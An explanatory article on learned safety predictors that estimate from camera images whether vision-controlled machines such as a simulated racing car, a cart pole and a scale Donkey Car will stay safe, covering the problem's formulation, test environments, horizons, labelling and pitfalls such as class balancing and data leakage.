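# Simple image-based control tasks as tests of learned safety predictors

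## Predicting safety from camera images

A learned safety predictor is a trained model that uses recent camera images from a moving machine, such as a car on a track or a cart balancing a pole, to estimate whether the machine will still be safe a short time later. A separate controller, usually a neural network, turns each image into a command for the wheels or motors. The predictor runs alongside the controller and does not change its commands. If the estimated chance of staying safe drops too low, a human or a simpler fallback controller can take over.

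Traditional methods for checking a machine's safety start from a few physical quantities, such as position and speed, but a controller that goes straight from pixels to commands never computes them. *How Safe Am I Given What I See?* (Mao, Sobolewski and Ruchkin, 2023) formally stated the resulting prediction problem, and *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025) extended it.

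### One turn of the loop

In the cart-pole task, a cart slides along a rail with a pole hinged to it, and the controller pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole upright. The *state* is the set of physical quantities that determine what happens next. Here there are four: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and the rate at which that angle is changing. A camera turns the state into an image with thousands of pixels, and the controller turns the image into an action, which is a push. The laws of motion then determine the next state from the current state and the push, and the cycle repeats.

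With i counting the time steps, one turn of the loop is

x(i+1) = f(x(i), u(i)),  y(i) = o(x(i)),  u(i) = h(y(i)).

Here x is the state, y the image, u the action, f the dynamics and h the controller. The observation model o includes the camera and everything else that determines how a state looks. The safety property φ(x) equals 1 if the state x is safe and 0 if it is not. For the cart and pole, the 2025 paper by Mao and colleagues sets φ to 1 while the pole is within 6 degrees of vertical, although the pole can swing as far as 48 degrees either way.

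The predictor has neither f nor o, and it never receives x. An experimenter working in a simulator can read x, which is how φ gets evaluated for training and scoring, but at run time there are only the images and the commands. The task is to take the last m images and a horizon of k steps, and to estimate

P(φ(x(i+k)) = 1 | y(i−m+1), …, y(i)).

This number is the safety chance. A simpler kind of predictor outputs only a yes-or-no safety label. The formal problem also requires an upper bound on the error of the estimated chance, and this bound must hold for at least a stated share of estimates. Conformal prediction derives such bounds from errors on held-out data.

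A safety predictor can use the current image, earlier images and the controller's commands. The current image shows the car's position, and a car at the edge of the track is in more danger than one in the middle. Earlier images add its speed and direction. The commands help because a car halfway round a bend is less likely to get round if the controller has not changed the steering angle.

### Why the answer is a probability

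Those three equations are deterministic. One step of the loop is F(x) = f(x, h(o(x))), so the state k steps from now is Fᵏ(x(i)), or F applied k times. φ of that state is either 0 or 1, and anyone who knew x(i) and F exactly could calculate which, without needing a probability.

A single image does not fully determine the state. If a photograph shows the pole leaning 3 degrees to the right, the pole may be falling or moving back up, and the photograph looks the same in both cases. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the examples of the video games Pong and Breakout, where a single frame shows the ball's position but not its direction. This is called partial observability, which means that the available observations leave part of the state undetermined.

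Velocity can be estimated from several frames because it is the change in position over time. Suppose, for illustration, that each image gives the pole's angle to within 0.05 degrees and that frames are 0.02 seconds apart, the time step of the cart-pole simulation in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026). The difference between two neighbouring frames can then be wrong by 0.1 degrees, so the estimated angular speed can be wrong by 5 degrees per second. Comparing the first and last of five frames reduces that error to 1.25 degrees per second, but the result is an average over 0.08 seconds, during which the pole has been speeding up or slowing down. An alternative to stacking frames is a recurrent network, which takes one frame at a time and carries a memory forward, as in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* (2015).

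Whatever the method, some uncertainty usually remains. Mao and colleagues represent it as a belief distribution D: the states compatible with the last m images, each weighted by how likely it is. The safety chance is then an average over that distribution,

P(φ(x(i+k)) = 1 | images) = E[φ(Fᵏ(x))], with x drawn from D.

The chance of safety is the share of image-compatible states from which the control loop ends in a safe state. If ten equally likely states fit the images and eight of them lead to safety, the chance is 0.8. If the images determine the state exactly, the chance is 0 or 1. Where the loop magnifies small differences between states, a longer horizon gives those differences more time to affect the outcome. Noise in the motion or the camera widens the spread of outcomes further, and the same formulation covers it.

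More frames help only with quantities that leave some trace in the images. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) uses a cooking robot to distinguish two ways this trace can be missing. In an *estimation gap*, the images do not reveal whether the robot is currently unsafe. For example, an ordinary colour camera cannot reliably show that a pan is too hot. In a *prediction gap*, the failure is visible once it happens, but the images give no reliable warning of it. A robot tilting an opaque bottle can detect a spill but cannot foresee one without knowing whether the bottle is full.

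### Why methods built on the state do not apply directly

Reachability analysis is the clearest example of a method that needs the system's state, which camera images do not provide directly. It starts from a set of possible states, such as a small box of positions, angles and speeds, computes a larger set containing every state the control loop could reach one step later, and repeats this k times. If none of the sets touches the unsafe region, the system is proven safe for those k steps from every starting state in the box. Two other families of methods depend on the state just as much. Barrier functions limit how quickly a system may approach the unsafe region, and trajectory predictors use the positions and velocities of vehicles to predict future ones.

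All of this is manageable when the controller receives the state itself, which is the case most verification research has addressed, according to *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026). *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why the calculation breaks down when the controller relies on a camera. First, there is no equation for the image o, so nobody can calculate which images a box of states would produce. Second, a neural network can stand in for the camera, but the calculation then has to pass through an image with a very large number of pixels. Each layer of the network widens the calculated sets, and after a few steps they may be too wide to prove anything.

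Geng and colleagues go on to reduce that slack, so the obstacle is a matter of difficulty and resources. A simpler obstacle is that the machine must know its current state to use even a perfect catalogue of safe states at run time, and the images leave that state uncertain.

### Learned substitutes for the state

Many predictors therefore learn a substitute. An *autoencoder* is a pair of neural networks trained together. The encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, and the decoder reconstructs the image from that list. Training penalises differences between the original and the reconstruction, which forces the list to keep most of what the image contains.

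That short list, called the *latent state*, has 32 numbers in the 2025 paper by Mao and colleagues, while the image has 4,096 pixels. The numbers need not correspond to any physical quantity, and they can omit a detail that occupies few pixels even if safety depends on it.

A *world model* is a learned model that predicts future images or latent states from past images and actions. To predict further ahead, it uses its own predictions as input, so its errors can build up. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stress in *Towards Safe World Models* that a world model's internal state is a learned summary of history and may differ from the physical state. They add that a physics simulator may come with explicit assumptions about where it is valid, while a learned model depends on how well its training data carry over to new cases.

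A predictor is *calibrated* if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. When it gives a 0.9 chance of safety, the outcome should be safe about nine times in ten. A calibrated predictor can still be useless as a warning. If 70 per cent of all cases end safely, a predictor that always outputs 0.7 is perfectly calibrated, but its output is the same for safe and unsafe cases.

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data used to train or calibrate a model and the data it receives in use. New lighting or a manoeuvre absent from the training data can cause it. The predictor itself can also cause it, because a world model's forecast images are often blurred or distorted, and a network trained to recognise danger in real images may misjudge them.

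### Three different questions about safety

"Will it be safe?" can mean at least three things, and a good answer to one may not answer another well.

1. Will this controller have the machine in a safe state at step k? That is, φ(x(i+k)) = 1.
2. Will this controller keep the machine safe at every step up to k? That is, φ(x(i+j)) = 1 for every j from 1 to k.
3. Does any safe continuation exist? That is, is there some sequence of actions, from this controller or any other, that keeps φ at 1 from now on?

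A system can be safe at step k without having been safe at every step before it. In the cart-pole task, for example, the pole can swing out to 10 degrees, past the 6-degree limit, and be upright again by step k. Published descriptions do not always distinguish between these two kinds of safety. The introduction to the 2025 paper by Mao and colleagues describes the goal as predicting the probability that a car stays on the track for the next k frames, which concerns every step, but the formal definition uses only φ(x(i+k)), which depends on the state at step k alone. If a system cannot recover from a failure, the two are equivalent, because being safe at step k implies having been safe at every earlier step.

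Otherwise it can be large. Control theorists distinguish *stage-wise* constraints, which bound the risk at each step, from *joint* constraints, which bound the risk over a whole trajectory (*Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies*, 2023). Suppose the chance of being safe is 0.99 at each of 60 steps. The chance of being safe throughout can then be anywhere from 0.40 to 0.99, depending on how the failures are spread across runs. It is 0.99 if they all fall in the same few runs, and can be as low as 0.40 if they fall in different runs. The lower limit follows from Boole's inequality, which puts the joint chance at no less than 1 − N + Ns for N steps with a chance s of being safe at each (*Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints*, 2021).

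Whether a safe continuation exists is a question about the machine and its surroundings, and the controller in use drops out of it. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, give the example of a drone flying towards an obstacle too fast to avoid it. The drone has not hit anything, so φ is still 1, but no command can save it. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, call such states "doomed" and identify them with a standard recursion,

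V(x) = min{ ℓ(x), max over u of V(f(x, u)) }.

Here ℓ(x) is a safety margin, such as the distance to an obstacle's edge, and is negative when the machine has failed. V(x) is the smallest margin the machine will have if it acts as well as possible from now on. If V(x) is negative, failure is unavoidable. The formula takes the maximum over all available actions and does not contain h.

A *safety filter* checks whether a safe continuation remains. It lets the controller act while one does, and overrides it when the machine is about to lose the last one. A safety predictor of the kind Mao and colleagues define instead predicts whether the machine will be safe at step k under its current controller. The two can disagree in either direction. A bad controller may be heading for a crash that a better one could easily avoid, and a car may still be on the track at step k but already going too fast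 for the next bend.

The disagreement matters because of how predictors are used. In their 2023 paper, Mao and colleagues name two uses, handing control to a human and switching to a fallback controller, but do not cover the design of either. Kim and colleagues describe one way to make the switch, called model-predictive shielding. A world model forecasts the next several steps under the controller's intended actions. If the highest predicted probability of failure over those steps stays below a threshold, the machine carries out those actions. Otherwise, it follows a fallback plan prepared in advance.

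A warning is only useful if it comes while the machine can still recover. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) lists several requirements for safe switching, including a justified region from which the machine can recover and enough lead time to cover delays in sensing and switching. The prediction horizon therefore has to be long enough for whoever or whatever takes over. At 0.02 seconds per step, a horizon of 30 steps gives 0.6 seconds of notice, which may be plenty for a fallback controller but is probably too little for a human who was looking elsewhere. Even with a longer horizon, a low predicted chance of safety at step k doesn't show whether anyone can still prevent the failure.

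## The environments and the reasons for choosing them

Mao and colleagues tested their predictors on a simulated racing car and a simulated cart and pole in 2023, and added a small physical car in 2025. Researchers on related problems use tasks of similar size. Nakamura and colleagues steer a car around a disc, and Geng and colleagues verify controllers for a pendulum and for an underpowered car in a valley.

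Most of the simulated tasks come from Gym, a library that OpenAI released in 2016 and that the Farama Foundation now maintains as Gymnasium. OpenAI built it for reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. Every task has the same interface: the program sends an action, and the library advances the physics by one time step and returns an observation and a reward. Because the library supplies the physics and graphics, someone testing a safety predictor mainly has to train a controller and decide what counts as unsafe.

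### The racing car

The camera looks straight down on a car and a stretch of track. According to the Farama Foundation's *Car Racing* documentation, the image is 96 by 96 pixels, in colour, the car starts at rest in the middle of the road, and every run has a new random track. The controller can either set continuous values for steering, throttle and brake or pick one of five commands: steer left, steer right, accelerate, brake or do nothing. Mao and colleagues used deep Q-networks as controllers. The five-command version suits these networks because they score every command on a finite list and pick the best one.

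The hidden state includes the car's position, heading and speed, but a strip along the bottom of the picture displays the true speed. The strip also shows four wheel sensors, the position of the steering wheel and a gyroscope reading, which indicates how fast the car is rotating. A predictor that learns to read the strip can get the speed from a single frame and relies less on earlier ones. In the 2023 tests, Mao and colleagues used grey images of 4,096 pixels, fewer than half as many as in the original picture. The strip is smaller in these images but may still be readable, so a tester who wants to hide the speed would have to crop it out.

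A state is unsafe when the car is off the track surface, but the game has no separate penalty for driving on the grass. The controller loses 0.1 points per frame and gains 1,000/N points for each of the track's N tiles it visits. A car that strays far enough to leave the playing field loses 100 points and ends the run. A controller that maximises this score may well cut a corner if that saves time. This is useful for testing safety predictors, because the controller has no direct reason to avoid the violations that the predictor has to foresee. It also means that a car can leave the road and be back on it by step k.

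### The cart pole

In the cart-pole task, the controller pushes the cart left or right with a fixed force. In the standard version, described in the Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole*, the controller receives the four state variables directly. An image-based test has to draw the scene, provide only the image, and keep the state variables for scoring. A single image shows neither the cart's velocity nor the pole's, so the cart pole is a cleaner test than the racing car of whether a predictor can work out motion from several frames.

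The standard version ends a run as soon as the pole leans more than 12 degrees or the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre. The tests by Mao and colleagues have a 6-degree safety limit but include leans of up to 48 degrees, so they must use a version that keeps running where the standard one would have stopped. This affects the test's difficulty, because a pole at 30 degrees is very easy to recognise as unsafe, and the hard cases lie close to the 6-degree limit.

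The limit also differs between papers. Geng and colleagues require the pole to stay within 12 degrees at each of 20 steps. A 9-degree lean is acceptable under their limit but a failure in the other paper, so cart pole scores are comparable only if the limits and the type of question match.

### The Dubins car

A Dubins car moves forward at a constant speed and can only steer. In the version that Nakamura and colleagues use, it travels at 1 metre per second and has three actions: turn left at 1.25 radians per second, turn right at the same rate, or go straight. Its state is its two position coordinates and its heading. The car is unsafe when it is inside a disc of radius 0.5 metres at the centre of an arena 2 metres wide. The disc takes up about a fifth of the arena, so a car that steers at random often enters it. The car can drive through the disc, and a run ends only after 100 steps or when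 the car leaves the arena.

The observation is a 128 by 128 pixel colour image and the car's heading as a number. The image shows the car's position and the speed is constant, so the predictor has almost everything it needs to determine the state. Most of the difficulty lies in working out which harmless-looking states lead into the disc whatever the car does.

The geometry is simple enough to do by hand. A car moving at 1 metre per second and turning at 1.25 radians per second follows a circle of radius R = 1/1.25 = 0.8 metres. Suppose it points straight at the centre of the disc from a distance D. If it now turns as hard as it can, the centre of its turning circle lies √(D² + R²) from the centre of the disc, so its path comes within √(D² + R²) − R of that centre. It misses the disc only if this distance is at least 0.5, which requires

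D ≥ √(1.3² − 0.8²) ≈ 1.02 metres.

The car therefore has to start turning by the time it is about half a metre from the edge of the disc, roughly half a second before it would hit. If it starts any later, a crash is certain, even though the picture still shows the car outside the disc.

### Pendulum and MountainCar

In Gym's Pendulum task, a motor has to swing a rod upright around a fixed pivot but is too weak to lift it directly. The state is the rod's angle and angular velocity, and the action is a torque. In MountainCar, a car in a valley has to rock back and forth until it has enough speed to climb the hill, and the state is its position and velocity. In both tasks, as in the cart pole task, a single image shows the angle or position but not the velocity. Geng and colleagues use greyscale images of 96 by 96 pixels for their benchmarks.

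Neither task has a natural unsafe state. Geng and colleagues ask whether the pendulum's angle falls to 0.15 radians (about 9 degrees) or less at some point within 20 steps, and whether the car reaches the hilltop within the same number of steps. Failure means not reaching the goal in time. The safety property φ depends on a single state, so it cannot express this kind of failure. A pendulum that reaches the top at step 12 and has swung past it by step 20 has succeeded, but its state at step 20 doesn't show that. Testing a safety predictor on these tasks would require changing the question or adding a forbidden region, such as speeds above a maximum. Geng and colleagues did not need to do this because they were verifying controllers.

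### The Donkey Car

The Donkey Car is an open-source kit for a radio-controlled car that drives itself by camera. Mao and colleagues ran physical cars on a two-lane track and counted staying in the right lane as safe and crossing the lane boundary as unsafe. *Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021) describes a comparable set-up in detail, using a 1:16 scale car. The track is 11 metres long and 52 centimetres wide, with three right bends and one left bend. The car's top speed is 1.4 metres per second, and its camera takes 21 images a second at 320 by 240 pixels. The controller chooses the steering angle while the throttle stays constant.

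Unlike the simulated racing car's camera, this one sits on the vehicle and looks ahead. Distant bends take up few pixels, and the image does not directly show the car's distance from the edge of its lane.

The physical car's true state is also unavailable. Stocco and colleagues' car records only images, steering and throttle, so they trained a network to estimate its sideways position from the images. The estimates were off by 2.3 centimetres on average, or about 4 per cent of the track's width. Mao and colleagues had people label more than 10,000 images, which took 5 to 10 hours.

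The physical state also contains quantities that a simulator can leave out. Stocco and colleagues found that the car drove worse when its battery fell below 11.8 volts (a full charge was 12.7 volts), and they recharged it to keep this from affecting the results. The battery's voltage does not appear in the camera images, so a predictor could at best infer a weak battery from how the car responds to commands.

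As with the cart pole, laboratories define failure differently. In the tests by Stocco and colleagues, the car follows the middle line of the road and fails when it leaves the road. In the tests by Mao and colleagues, the middle line is the boundary between safe and unsafe.

### Horizons in seconds

Papers report horizons in time steps, which makes it hard to see how much warning a prediction gives. The racing car's source code sets 50 frames per second, or 0.02 seconds per frame, and the cart pole has the same time step. For the Donkey Car, Stocco and colleagues measured 21 frames per second, which is a reasonable guide, although another laboratory's car may run at a different rate. The table converts to seconds the horizons that Mao and colleagues tested in their two papers.

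| Task and year of test | Time per step | Horizon in steps | Horizon in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car, 2023 | 0.02 s | 20 to 200 | 0.4 to 4.0 |
| Racing car, 2025 | 0.02 s | 60 to 180 | 1.2 to 3.6 |
| Cart pole, 2023 | 0.02 s | 3 to 27 | 0.06 to 0.54 |
| Cart pole, 2025 | 0.02 s | 10 to 30 | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| Donkey Car, 2025 | about 0.048 s | 30 to 90 | about 1.4 to 4.3 |

The conversion assumes that one time step is one frame. Some controllers hold each command for several frames to save computation. If each command lasted four frames and steps were counted in commands, the racing car's horizons would be four times as long. Mao and colleagues introduce their 2023 paper with the problem of whether a racing car will stay on the track for the next 5 seconds. With one frame per step, the longest horizon is slightly shorter than that.

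Half a second of warning is much longer relative to the pace of the task for a cart pole than for a car, because a pole falls much faster than a car drifts off a road. Seconds are therefore not a fair measure of difficulty across tasks. With Gym's standard gravity, masses and pole length, a pole that starts at rest with a 1-degree lean and gets no net push leans about 1.3 degrees after 0.2 seconds, 2.6 degrees after 0.4 seconds and 5.5 degrees after 0.6 seconds. The 30-step horizon is roughly the time a slight lean takes to reach the 6-degree limit if the controller does nothing useful.

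For the Donkey Car, distance is a more useful measure than time. At 1.4 metres per second, the car covers 6 metres in 90 frames, more than half a lap of the 11-metre track that Stocco and colleagues describe. A prediction that far ahead depends on bends that may not be in view yet. A predictor trained on the same track can memorize where the car tends to fail, so a good score may partly reflect memorization. The simulated racing car avoids this problem because its tracks are random.

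### Why researchers don't simply use recorded driving

Mao and colleagues chose simulated environments over real-world recordings such as the Waymo Open Dataset, a public collection of sensor data from Waymo's self-driving cars. They argue that a study of safety prediction needs many safety violations, which real-world data rarely contain. They add that a simulator can supply as much data as needed, along with the true state.

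They give no figure for how rare violations are, but a rough calculation supports them. If violations occur r times per mile and cars average v miles per hour, then collecting N violations takes N/(r × v) hours of driving. If there are two crashes per million miles, about the rate of police-reported crashes on American roads, and traffic averages 30 miles per hour, then a thousand crashes take 500 million miles, or about 17 million hours. A single car would have to drive day and night for 1,900 years, and a fleet of 1,000 cars would need nearly two years. Even a dataset of 500 hours of video would contain only 0.03 crashes on average.

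A thousand unsafe cases is a reasonable number to ask for. A predictor's false positive rate, one of its main scores, is the share of truly unsafe cases that it calls safe ("positive" means "safe" here). If the true rate is 25 per cent and the test contains 1,000 independent unsafe cases, the measured rate will usually be within 3 percentage points of the true rate. With 10 unsafe cases, it can easily be off by more than 20 points. Adding more safe driving to the test doesn't reduce this error, because only unsafe cases count towards the rate.

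The racing-car experiments used 240,000 samples for training and 60,000 each for calibration, validation and testing. If each of these 420,000 samples were a separate frame, they would amount to 2.3 hours of simulated driving. The simulator can run faster than real time and on several processors at once.

The argument from rarity is weaker for milder violations. Crossing a lane boundary, which counts as unsafe for the Donkey Car, is much more common than crashing. If drivers drifted out of their lane once every ten hours, 10,000 hours of driving would yield 1,000 cases, and 100 cars driving continuously could record that in less than a week. Recorded data might well be enough to test a predictor of lane departures, though someone would still have to separate the dangerous departures from the deliberate ones.

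Recordings have another problem that more driving does not solve. The safety chance depends on which controller is steering, and a recording shows only what happened under the original driver. If a different controller would have braked earlier, the recording has no frames of what would have followed, and its safety label describes only the original driver's outcome. In a simulator, a researcher can run the new controller. Because situations on a road happen only once, a researcher also needs a simulator to restart from many states that fit the same images and estimate the safety chance directly by counting how many runs end safely.

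### Cost and a computable answer

Simulated crashes cost nothing, and the computing needs are modest. Mao and colleagues did their heavy training on a single data-centre graphics processor, an Nvidia A100, and collected the data on an ordinary workstation. Testing full-size cars to their limits, by contrast, is expensive and dangerous, and most university groups cannot do it, as Stocco and colleagues point out.

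Another advantage of the smallest systems is that a computer can calculate the set of safe states numerically from the equations of motion. Nakamura and colleagues chose the Dubins car for this reason and acknowledge that the task does not need a method as elaborate as theirs. The usual calculation places a grid over the state space and solves the recursion for V at every grid point. With 100 points per variable, the three variables of the Dubins car give a million grid points, the four of the cart pole give 100 million, and a system with six gives a trillion. The calculation can therefore check a learned predictor only on very small systems, and the racing car, with its wheels and sliding tyres, probably has too many variables for a full grid.

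Recorded driving contains few violations and doesn't include the underlying state, which are good reasons to use a simulator instead. But they aren't reasons to choose a racing car seen from above over a realistic driving simulator, which also has plenty of crashes and a known state. The reasons for that choice are that simple tasks take fewer resources to run and that, for the very smallest ones, the correct answer can be computed.

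### What the alternatives offer

Dashcam collections are the most direct response to the shortage of real crash data. Researchers gather clips of collisions and near misses and train a network to give a warning before the impact. The clips show real streets, weather and other drivers, none of which appears in the cart pole. Researchers cannot rerun a clip with a different controller, so the data do not allow closed-loop testing. The hidden state, including exact speeds and distances, is also unknown, and often so are the driver's steering and braking.

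The way people assemble these collections distorts predicted probabilities in particular. If half of the clips end in a crash, a predictor that fits the collection well will give crashes an average probability of about 0.5. Suppose it gives a scene a crash probability of 0.5. In traffic where only one comparable moment in 10,000 precedes a crash, the same visual evidence would justify a probability of about 0.0001. The correction is simple if the true crash frequency is known, but a collection of crash clips does not supply it. Dashcam data are therefore better suited to testing whether a network recognises the signs of an approaching collision than whether its predicted probability of safety is right.

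CARLA is an open-source driving simulator with three-dimensional streets. Like Gym, it allows closed-loop control and provides the true state, but its images are much more realistic. Geng and colleagues use it for a braking task in which a car approaches a stopped vehicle and must stop without hitting it, but not too far away. The car would hit the vehicle about one second after the start if it did not brake, and the test runs for 20 steps of 0.1 seconds.

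In this experiment, two short equations govern the car's motion, one for the distance and one for the speed. At each step the controller receives the stored CARLA image whose distance is closest to the current one. CARLA therefore supplies only the images, and the dynamics are as simple as those of a Gym task. This was a sensible choice for Geng and colleagues, who needed equations they could analyse. A predictor test doesn't need such equations, so it could use CARLA's own vehicle physics, with traffic and pedestrians. That would provide thousands of violations and exact labels, but it would require more computing and there would be no computed set of safe states to compare against.

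Scaled vehicles such as the Donkey Car have real cameras and motors and drive in real light. They can crash without hurting anyone, but they do not crash on their own as often as a tester might need. Stocco and colleagues trained three controllers for the physical car, and each drove 50 laps in a row without leaving the road. To cause failures, they corrupted the camera images during driving with noise, blur, artificial fog and similar effects. In about 70 per cent of 285 physical laps with corrupted images, the car failed or temporarily left the road.

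Researchers can therefore provoke failures on a physical car, but how they do so affects what the predictor learns. A predictor trained on failures caused by blur, for example, may learn to treat blur as the sign of danger. Using a mediocre controller is less intrusive, since it also fails on clean images. Either way, someone has to put the car back on the track after each failure, and labeling requires human work or an estimate of the car's position. Scaled vehicles make more sense as a second test, after tests in a simulator have ruled out the predictors that do not work.

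### Suites for safe reinforcement learning

Two collections of simulated tasks appear to solve the problem already. Safety-Gymnasium has robots that move towards goals while avoiding hazards, and HASARD has first-person tasks built on the engine of the video game Doom. Both can supply camera images, and both report a *cost* whenever the machine violates a safety rule.

Benchmarks for safe reinforcement learning rank controllers by how much reward they collect and how well they limit safety violations, whereas a safety predictor has to predict when a given controller will fail. A controller that crashes in 2 out of 100 runs does well on such a benchmark, but a predictor that always outputs "safe" would be right about 98 of those runs while missing both crashes. A controller that crashes in half of its runs ranks near the bottom of the benchmark but is an excellent source of test data for a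 predictor.

A researcher could still use these environments by taking a fixed controller from one of the suites, recording its images and actions, and turning the cost signal into safety labels. The scenes would be richer than those in the racing car task, with hazards that can be out of view or behind the machine. The simulator would still provide a closed loop and access to the true state.

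## Turning runs into labelled data

A simulator produces long runs, but a predictor learns from separate examples. Each example pairs a few recent images with a label for whether the machine was actually safe k steps later. Mao and colleagues converted runs into examples in much the same way in both of their papers. Several choices in that conversion can change a predictor's score even if the predictor stays the same.

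### From a run to a sample

Mao and colleagues ran three deep Q-network controllers for each of the two simulated tasks and cut the recordings into windows of m consecutive images, where m is 15 for the racing car and 5 for the cart pole. At 0.02 seconds per step, these windows cover 0.3 and 0.1 seconds. They labelled each window from the simulator's record of the true state k steps after the last image. With a horizon of 60 steps, for example, frames 101 to 115 of a racing-car run form one window, and the state at frame 175 determines its label. A run of 1,000 frames yields 926 overlapping windows, or 786 if the horizon is 200 steps.

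A run may end fewer than k steps after a window, so the tester has to decide what to do with the last windows. Discarding them does little harm if runs end on a timer. But if runs end because the machine has failed, as in the standard cart-pole task, this removes the windows just before a failure, which matter most for a safety predictor.

The 2023 paper has two kinds of dataset. One contains only images and labels, all from a single fixed controller. The other also stores the command that went with each image, so it can mix data from several controllers. For the 2025 paper, Mao and colleagues kept only the second kind and randomly divided the simulated data for each task into four sets.

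| Set | Racing car | Cart pole | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 240,000 | 90,000 | Fitting the predictors |
| Calibration | 60,000 | 90,000 | Choosing settings and correcting the predicted probabilities |
| Validation | 60,000 | 90,000 | Computing the error bounds |
| Test | 60,000 | 90,000 | Computing the scores |

Here the calibration set is used to choose settings, and the validation set yields the bound. This may confuse readers from neighbouring fields, because most machine learning uses the validation set to choose settings, and conformal prediction gets its bound from the calibration set. The sets have to be separate because a correction fitted to one set of data partly fits the noise in it, and so looks better on that set than it will on new data.

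### A label from a single moment

The label φ(x(i+k)) depends only on the state at step i+k, so it misses any failure from which the machine recovers before then. How much this matters depends on how often the machine fails and recovers. Suppose a car leaves the road once every 500 steps and takes 50 steps to get back. 10 per cent of windows are labelled unsafe, whatever the horizon. If a window counted as safe only when the car stayed on the road at every step up to k, 22 per cent of windows would be unsafe at a horizon of 60 steps and 46 per cent at 180.

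In a simulator, the stricter label needs no extra data because the recording already contains all the states in between. The label is the smallest of φ(x(i+1)), …, φ(x(i+k)). Mao and colleagues acknowledge that their safety properties don't cover requirements over time, and they suggest linear temporal logic, a formal notation for such requirements, as an extension. They also trained predictors to output the time until the first violation, but these did poorly, which they attributed to the output being too complex to learn.

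This definition also means that many unsafe cases may be easy to predict, because a machine that is already unsafe will often still be unsafe a few steps later. In the example above, a rule that repeats the present label would be right for 92 per cent of windows at a horizon of 20 steps and would catch 60 per cent of the unsafe cases. At 60 steps it would catch none. The cart pole data probably contain many of these easy cases, since they include leans far beyond the limit. A test of advance warning should therefore give a separate score for windows in which the machine is still safe.

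### Balanced classes

Mao and colleagues found that the share of unsafe labels rises with the horizon. One likely reason is that runs start in a safe state, and a longer horizon takes its labels from later in the run. They resampled the data with replacement to get equal numbers of safe and unsafe cases. In the 2023 paper they did this to both the training and test data, but in the 2025 paper they describe it only for the training data.

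Balancing the training data makes sense. If 99 per cent of the examples are safe, a network can do well in training by always answering "safe". Balancing the test data also has a point, because it stops the scores at different horizons from drifting apart just because the mix of cases has changed. The main score in both papers is the F1 score,

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of safe cases that the predictor calls safe, FP the number of unsafe cases it calls safe, and FN the number of safe cases it calls unsafe. A predictor that always answers "safe" gets an F1 of 0.67 on balanced data and 0.995 on data that are 99 per cent safe.

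More realistic predictors are affected too. One that recognises 90 per cent of safe cases and has a false positive rate (FPR) of 35 per cent has an F1 of 0.80 on balanced data, but 0.91 if four cases in five are safe. If the test data for the 2025 paper kept their natural balance, F1 scores from the two papers can't be compared directly. The FPR doesn't depend on the balance of safe and unsafe cases, because its calculation uses only the unsafe ones.

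Some results in the online appendix to the 2023 paper are hard to reconcile with balanced test data. For one type of racing-car predictor, Mao and colleagues list an undefined FPR at most horizons. The FPR calculation divides by the number of unsafe cases, so the most likely explanation is that some test sets had none, in which case resampling could not have balanced them.

Repeating unsafe windows to balance the test set also adds no information. If 6,000 of 60,000 test windows are unsafe, a balanced set of the same size contains 30,000 unsafe entries, but each of the 6,000 windows appears about five times. A margin of error calculated as if the 30,000 entries were separate cases would be less than half as wide as it should be.

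### How often an alarm is right

Someone who has to respond to a predictor's alarms will want to know how many of them are real, and a balanced test gives a very flattering answer. Let p be the share of cases that are unsafe and a the share of safe cases that set off a false alarm. The share of alarms that are right is then

p(1 − FPR) / [p(1 − FPR) + (1 − p)a].

Suppose a is 10 per cent and the FPR is 35 per cent, so the predictor raises an alarm in 65 per cent of unsafe cases. These figures are close to those for one racing-car predictor in the 2023 tests, which had an FPR of 34 per cent at a horizon of 120 steps. Its F1 score implies false alarms in about 12 per cent of safe cases if the test data were balanced. The table shows the results for 10,000 cases.

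| | Half of cases unsafe | 1 in 100 unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe cases | 5,000 | 100 |
| Correct alarms | 3,250 | 65 |
| False alarms | 500 | 990 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 87% | 6% |

Both columns show the same predictor, with the same error rate in each class. But the second column has 99 times as many safe cases as unsafe ones, so false alarms far outnumber correct ones.

At 50 frames per second, a minute of driving has 3,000 frames. If 1 in 100 is unsafe, about 317 frames would set off an alarm, and only about 20 of those alarms would be correct. Neighbouring frames look alike, so a driver would notice bursts of alarms rather than 317 separate ones. But most bursts would probably be false, and the driver would soon stop paying attention to them.

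For half the alarms to be correct at this base rate, the predictor could raise false alarms in only about 0.66 per cent of safe cases, one fifteenth of the original rate. A tester can reach this rate by raising the alarm threshold, but the predictor will then miss more unsafe cases. The number of additional misses depends on how well the predictor separates safe and unsafe cases.

The base rate depends on the controller and on where the machine is driving, so no single value is right for a test. A tester can report the FPR and the false alarm rate separately. Anyone who knows how often their own machine is in danger can then work out how far to trust an alarm.

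### Neighbouring frames in different sets

Splitting data at random is standard when the examples are independent, but windows from the same run are not. Two racing-car windows that start one step apart share 14 of their 15 images. They also nearly always have the same label, because the label changes only when the car crosses the edge of the track. If one window goes into the training set and the other into the test set, the predictor is tested on an example almost identical to one it trained on, which is called *leakage*.

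With the set sizes in the table above, a random split of consecutive racing-car windows would put 57 per cent of them in the training set. The chance that at least one of a test window's two immediate neighbours is in the training set would then be 82 per cent, rising to 97 per cent for its four nearest neighbours. For the cart pole, where the training set has only a quarter of the data, the chance for the two immediate neighbours is 44 per cent. But cart-pole windows up to four steps apart share at least one image, and the chance that at least one of the eight neighbours within that distance is in the training set is 90 per cent.

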